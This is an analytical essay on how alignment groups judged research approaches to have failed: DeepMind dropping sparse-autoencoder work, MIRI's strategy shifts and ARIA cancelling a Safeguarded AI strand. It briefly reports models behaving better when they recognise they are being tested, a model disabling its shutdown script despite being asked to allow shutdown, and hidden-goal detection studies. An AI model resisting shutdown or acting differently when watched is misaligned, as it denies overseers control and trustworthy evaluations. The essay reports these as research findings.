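Alignment groups have mostly judged for themselves when an approach had failed, and then explained the decision in public. Few have had an outsider ready to apply a criterion agreed months earlier. One of the most detailed public explanations comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which announced in December 2025 that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. A major reason was its disappointment with one technique.

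### A dictionary for a model's activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely means much, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the list as accurately as it can by adding together only a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for something recognisable, such as a place or a kind of programming mistake.

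In an earlier progress update, a Google DeepMind team listed its two main goals as building sparse autoencoders for larger models and studying their basic science. The team recalls in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders because they might provide a readable version of any activation, which would make many other problems far easier.

The team measured progress by how accurately the dictionary rebuilt the activations for a given number of entries. The scores improved. Perfect reconstruction would have been a major success, but the team couldn't tell what a smaller error let anyone do with the dictionary. The team thinks it found little evidence for or against its main hope in the first six months after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential paper on the technique.

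### The predictions that failed

The team learned more from a prediction about probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example from harmful and harmless requests. It learns how much weight to give each number in those activations. A probe built on a sparse autoencoder uses the autoencoder's dictionary entries instead. The team expected this version to handle unfamiliar data better, reasoning that a classifier people can interpret should be more robust.

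Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoder probes did worse than linear probes, which took little compute and worked very well. After this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study led by Kantamneni and Engels that included members of the DeepMind team, reached a similar conclusion. It tested autoencoder probes in conditions where a better representation should help, such as scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar examples, and they still did no better overall than ordinary methods. Autoencoders seemed at first to help with other jobs, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*,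 the researchers describe repeatedly finding a promising result, then seeing the advantage vanish after they looked hard for a strong rival method. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, and if they had stopped at the first comparison, they would have had several successes to report to a funder.

Sparse autoencoders also disappointed in work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it often recognised that it was in a test and chose the most ethical action. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one. The DeepMind team remarks that in 2024 it "would certainly have predicted" that autoencoders would make this easier.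 This is weaker evidence than the probe result, because the team is saying in hindsight what it would have predicted.

Some results favored autoencoders. In one study, they did better at detecting personal information, though not when the data were only in English. They have also helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as internal signals that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. So the team still uses them for discovery, but recommends building a dataset and a simpler tool when researchers already know what they want to study. By Lakatos's standard, this revision is respectable because the narrower claim has led to new findings that researchers could check.

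The team believes it would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks from the start. This is plausible, since a linear probe is easy to build and the comparison needed no advance in theory. Some of the delay may have been unavoidable, because a failure with small or badly trained autoencoders would have proved little, and somebody had to improve them before the test was fair. But the team made an avoidable mistake by continuing to improve a score without asking what purpose it served.

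### Two weeks, then a test

The team could have responded by demanding an impact story for every project. It does start what it calls focused projects from a theory of change, but it has a different rule for exploratory ones:

1. Start in a setting that looks useful for several reasons, such as studying how models reason at length or why a real model deceived someone.
2. Set a time limit and follow your curiosity. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and recommends stepping back every few days to ask what the main idea is.
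3. When the time is up, look for a proxy task that would confirm the insight. It can be as simple as predicting what effect a particular change to the model will have.
4. If you can't find one, move on. Anyone who wants to continue should set a second limit and not extend the project again.

In a footnote, the team calls two weeks aggressive and says the ideal length varies. An appendix gives a gentler version of the rule, in which researchers check in after two weeks and may continue if they see progress or still have ideas. A researcher with ideas but no results would have to stop under the first version but could probably continue under the second.

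One of the team's examples, which it admits to having tidied up, began with the question of what a model learns when developers train it to reason. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model, word by word, to see where the models' predictions differed. Most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the word "Wait", the base model was also fairly good at correcting itself.

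This suggested that the base model already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. The researchers tested this by having the base model write the answers while the reasoning model only signaled when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers hadn't planned this test at the start and chose it based on what they had found, but it could still have failed, and a failure would have counted against their explanation.

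Under the rule, researchers follow their curiosity during the work, but their starting point and final claims are scrutinized. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's team says an exploratory project doesn't need a single, confident theory of change, but should have at least one somewhat plausible story about how it could help.

Petra planned to start by looking for her growth rings in small networks, and she would find this step harder than the last. The team holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard because it may uncover only quirks that larger systems don't share. She would have to start with a bigger model or give a stronger reason for starting small.

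The time limit is the most debatable part. Suppose a researcher has 24 weeks, one idea in ten is good, and eight weeks are always enough to recognise a good one. She can give three ideas eight weeks each and expect to find 0.3 good ones. Or she can give 12 ideas two weeks each and expect to find 1.2 multiplied by the share of good ideas that look promising within two weeks. She finds more good ideas with the two-week limit if that share is above a quarter. But she will always miss the good ones that take longer to look promising, and those could be the most valuable.

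The DeepMind team describes a project that its own rule might have ended. A group working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic asked what a model's "assistant" character is, and explored for a month or two without a clear goal. It found a pattern in the activations that seemed to represent the character, then devised practical tests, such as whether strengthening the pattern made the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team accepts that starting from proxy tasks might have led nowhere. It thinks Lindsey can work with looser limits because his team sees new models first and has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. A funder could quite easily verify early access to models, but would struggle to verify good judgement in someone without a record.

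The rule also works better inside a laboratory than between a funder and a grantee. A two-week first look would use only about £3,100 of Petra's £40,000 grant. But the Long-Term Future Fund's median reply time was 29 days, so applying separately for each look would take longer than the two weeks of research. The foundation could instead give Petra the full six months and ask her to set these limits herself and discuss each decision with a colleague outside the project.

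### What a task can miss

The critic who called the pragmatic approach a trap, because tasks can crowd out understanding, also thinks it disadvantages researchers who look inside a model. They do extra work but compete with people who don't, so a real discovery about how the model works can lose to a better-worded prompt.

The team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. In its main example, some researchers gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. But the team concedes in a footnote that the investigators could search a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The critic could fairly reply that people could succeed without understanding the model, even on a task designed to measure that understanding.

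A better answer is to test predictions, as the team did in its work on shutdown. Researchers told a model solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, concluded that conflicting instructions had confused the model, and predicted that a clearer prompt would solve the problem. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, a research group that had studied the same behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The explanation was probably right for Gemini, but it may not hold for every model.

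Other critics think short time limits make researchers miss breakthroughs. The team says this might be true, and that its own members disagree about how much undirected work to do. It also thinks researchers should judge ambitious reverse-engineering, like all other work, by how much it helps with tasks. That standard seems fair for tools people already want to use, but premature for a theory that needs years of work before it can predict anything. The team partly accepts this point by allowing longer limits for slow work, such as designing new kinds of network.

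### Ngo's objection to reasoning from consequences

Ngo had objected to the team's post in December 2025 because he thought such reasoning steers people away from science. In *What just happened?* (2026), he makes a different argument, that researchers who justify their work by its consequences can easily deceive themselves. The future could unfold in many ways, so someone who wants to do a project can nearly always find a scenario in which it helps. Salaries, prestige and the wish to matter then influence which scenario seems likely. He adds that the alignment community made this worse by being reluctant to criticise powerful people in public.

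Ngo's best example is the argument from "overhangs". Some researchers said that faster AI progress now would use up the easy improvements, making later progress slower and safer. Ngo observes that each of them could choose the ingredient they wanted to speed up, such as algorithms or investment, and assume that another ingredient would limit progress later. If enough people make this argument about different ingredients, none will be left to limit later progress.

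Ngo recalls that at OpenAI, where he started in 2021, a colleague presented a web-browsing model as alignment work because a model that looks things up might be more honest. He says that ChatGPT later inherited much of that project's code. This kind of justification is hard to test because it depends on what would have happened without the project. Ngo isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, and says that judging it would take more large-scale reasoning about consequences than he can do reliably.

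Yet one of his remedies resembles the procedure Petra and her foundation agreed on. He wants people to state their cruxes, the beliefs a decision depends on, and either admit when events disprove them or say publicly that their reasons have changed. He prefers individuals to do this, because a group statement makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. His argument therefore threatens some links in a theory of change more than others. Petra can test whether the marks survive further training, but she can't run an experiment to find out whether the world is safer because she took the job.

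Ngo proposes a standard that others can hold him to, which is that research is reliably valuable if people of high integrity do it to gain deep scientific understanding. This standard avoids guesses about distant effects, but people can deceive themselves about depth and integrity too, whereas a test result, such as a probe scoring worse than its rival, is harder to explain away.

The first reply to his post came from a member of the research group ACS, who said the group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable in early 2023 and chose not to pursue or publish them. The group got almost no credit for this, and had trouble raising money and keeping staff. Another reader answered that anyone who remembers what is at stake should happily accept those consequences. The ACS researcher doubted that most people could, because their beliefs tend to shift until the rewarding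 choice looks like the right one. He would rather change the rewards. Ngo replied that a few leaders who behaved well would make it easier for others to do so.

If the ACS researcher is right, asking for honest cruxes won't achieve much while funders give grants to people who never drop one. A funder could ask applicants which important belief they have dropped and count a good answer in their favour.

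### MIRI's two changes of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit and one of the oldest alignment groups, has changed direction several times. MIRI says it first focused on alignment in about 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided he had been wrong to think that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. He abandoned that stated belief through reasoning rather than experiment, and this changed what the organisation did.

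MIRI (2017) announced that it would explore new research directions alongside its existing mathematical work. It hoped to find foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual method of training neural networks. It planned to hire around ten research staff over two years and had added eight by late 2019. By then it thought it was making steady progress, but the concrete results had been disappointing.

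A year later, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Progress had been too slow for the time they thought was left before very powerful AI. He didn't know whether they had carried out the research badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was wrong.

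These are close to the possibilities Weiss wanted evaluators to distinguish, and MIRI had no test that could do so. Outsiders couldn't help much either, because MIRI kept most of this research private for fear of speeding up AI. Ngo sees the secrecy as a mark of integrity, since MIRI gave up recognition for it, but it also meant that few people could have told MIRI earlier that the work was failing.

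Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's funding was more stable. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, above its central forecast of $6.8 million mainly because of the pandemic, and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, and postponed its usual winter fundraiser until its plans were clearer. This security probably made it easier for MIRI to admit failure, whereas an organisation that needed good results to pay its staff might have reported steady progress.

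The second change took longer. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it was looking for new approaches with better odds of solving the alignment problem. According to MIRI (2024), it instead shifted towards policy and public communication in 2023 and made research a lower priority. By then it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time. It also saw that policymakers were discussing extinction more often and more seriously after the release of ChatGPT, which made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI seem more achievable.

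Some readers praised MIRI's humility, and one asked whether people hired for technical research could do policy work. Another predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage technical research. One way to test this prediction would be to ask new researchers whether MIRI's pessimism affected their choice of work.

### ARIA cancels a strand

The UK agency ARIA changed course faster, and with more money at stake. In early 2024, it published the thesis for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which planned for AI to solve problems in areas such as energy or transport and supply mathematical guarantees that its solutions were safe. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checked such guarantees. The programme's three strands were to build the mathematical tools, develop AI systems that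 could use them, and apply both to real problems.

ARIA opened the first call for the second strand in April 2025 (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025)). ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 Programme Solicitation Call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October for a second phase, in which the chosen team would work until the end of 2027. As that deadline approached, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, because general AI models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the abilities he had planned to fund to emerge without that funding. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that one of the colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping the selection immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do that, but he and the chief executive both agreed.

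Dalrymple's evidence was that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, as measurements by the evaluation group METR confirmed. He stressed that he was responding to a run of four or five models rather than to a single surprise. But he didn't give his original forecasts, so readers can't tell how far off they were or whether a smaller error would have led to the same decision.

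In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million meant for the cancelled strand, about 30% of the programme's budget, went to the mathematical tools instead. She adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The third strand changed as well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of the best. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced him as director. Contracts for the mathematical tools didn't change. ARIA could move this quickly partly because it hadn't yet committed the money for the next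 phases. Acting on the same evidence would have been much harder if it had signed a contract with a team until 2027.

### Tests or explanations?

| | DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | MIRI's 2017 directions | ARIA's cancelled strand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that counted | Simpler probes did better | Few concrete results and little time left | General AI models improved faster than expected |
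| Time before the change | Roughly a year of concentrated work | More than three years | Under two years from the thesis, about six months from the first call |
| Staff | The team moved to other projects | Some left, others changed projects | The director became an adviser |
| Money | The team gave no figures | Little change expected in the next year's spending | £18 million moved to another strand |

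Only the probe comparison clearly tested a specific prediction. It measured the autoencoders against a rival method, and either could plausibly have won. But the team doesn't report deciding in advance what it would do if the autoencoders lost. One failed prediction couldn't settle whether the technique was worth the field's investment, so the team had to make a judgement, and others could reasonably make a different one.

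MIRI's account is mostly a retrospective explanation. The 2017 directions had an aim, but outsiders cannot check a feeling like "sufficient hope". MIRI could have made the work a test by writing down in 2017 a result it expected by the end of 2019, perhaps a small system built on the new foundations, and sharing that prediction in confidence with a few trusted critics. It might then have stopped a year earlier, or found that the theory was sound but the team needed different skills.

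ARIA's case falls in between. Dalrymple's expectations about AI progress were wrong, and independent measurements showed the trend. But the agency says that rapid progress falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Nothing can strictly falsify a claim that something might not happen. A more testable version would have predicted that no company would release a specific capability to the public by a specific date.

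In all three cases, the people who chose the approach also decided that it had failed. They deserve credit for their candour, and it would be a mistake to punish them for it by instead funding groups that never report a failure. But ARIA's experience suggests that they may not see every option. Dalrymple had already concluded that the selection would probably fail, but it took a colleague from outside the programme to suggest ending it.

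Ammann's revised thesis goes further than most by listing questions the programme expects to keep revisiting. One is whether to assume that leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme ends in 2027, so it will need to track an earlier sign, such as how often models disobey clear instructions while writing proofs, and decide what level would make it change its plans.
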